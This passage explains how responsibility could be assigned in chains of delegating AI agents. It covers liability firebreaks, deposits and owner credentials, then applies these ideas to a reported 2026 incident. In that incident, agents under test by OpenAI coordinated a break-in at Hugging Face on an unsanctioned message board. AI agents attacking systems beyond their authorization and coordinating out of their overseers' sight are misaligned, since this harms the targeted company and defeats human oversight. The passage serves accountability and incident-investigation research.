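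- **Liability:** If the chair suffers a loss, it holds B liable under their agreement, and B can then claim against C. B can't excuse itself by blaming its subcontractor.
- **Checking:** B checks C's work and passes on signed statements about it. The chair checks B's own work and whether B checked C's properly.
- **Permissions:** B can give C only the access that C needs for its part of the task.

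This matches the view of Royakkers and colleagues that an agent remains responsible for a task it delegates. Tomašev and colleagues also propose making sanctions effective by having an agent deposit money before it starts, which it loses if its work proves faulty.

In a long chain, the person who gave the first instruction can't check every agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. This closes a responsibility gap by agreement, so no one has to work out who could have prevented the failure. But an agent that accepts liability may be liable for an error that no reasonable check would have found, and an agent that wants to avoid liability could stop and ask every time. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests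 may approve them without much thought, and that an organization might include people in a chain merely to take the blame.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a simpler design, in which a digital credential links each agent to an accountable human owner. For example, Alice could authorize her agent to trade up to $50,000 during a fixed period. The credential identifies who must answer for the agent's trades, but it doesn't show whether Alice or the agent could have prevented a loss. Both works present designs without testing them on working chains of agents.

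### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to a summary with the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

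Some agents that used the board may have contributed nothing useful to the attack, so using it does not by itself make an agent causally responsible. To judge a particular agent's responsibility, investigators would need to know what the other agents and OpenAI's staff could have done, and what would have happened if that agent had acted differently.

If the model includes OpenAI's staff and they could have stopped the agents in time, no agent is actively responsible, because the agents' actions did not guarantee the break-in. There were so many agents on the board that others could perhaps have replaced most of those that helped, so many of the helpers may not be passively responsible either. An agent is more likely to be passively responsible if it found a method nobody else would have found. Even an agent that took no part could be passively responsible if it was able to warn the staff.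 Hundreds of agents might be contributively responsible, but investigators could not test every possible group of agents, because each agent belongs to more than 10³⁶⁰ of them.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that a thorough investigation requires investigators to be able to run all the models involved, reproduce their behaviour in similar situations and read complete transcripts. Counterfactual judgments of responsibility would require much the same access.

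To assign blame, investigators would also need to know what each agent understood. A LessWrong page about the investigation quotes a passage about one agent that recognized malicious activity and decided not to take part. At least one agent could therefore refuse, though the others may have had different information. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that AI systems do not act, because they cannot oppose the process that a person starts. On that view, the refusal was also a product of the process. This counts against holding the agents morally responsible, but the causal notions require only that different outputs would have led to different results.

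OpenAI is accountable for the test because it ran it, whether or not any individual agent meets any of the definitions. Others can ask the company to explain why its safeguards failed and what it will change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher also spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. A commenter on the LessWrong page objects that OpenAI set very restrictive terms for this access, and suggests that the law should require companies to allow outside investigations after serious incidents.
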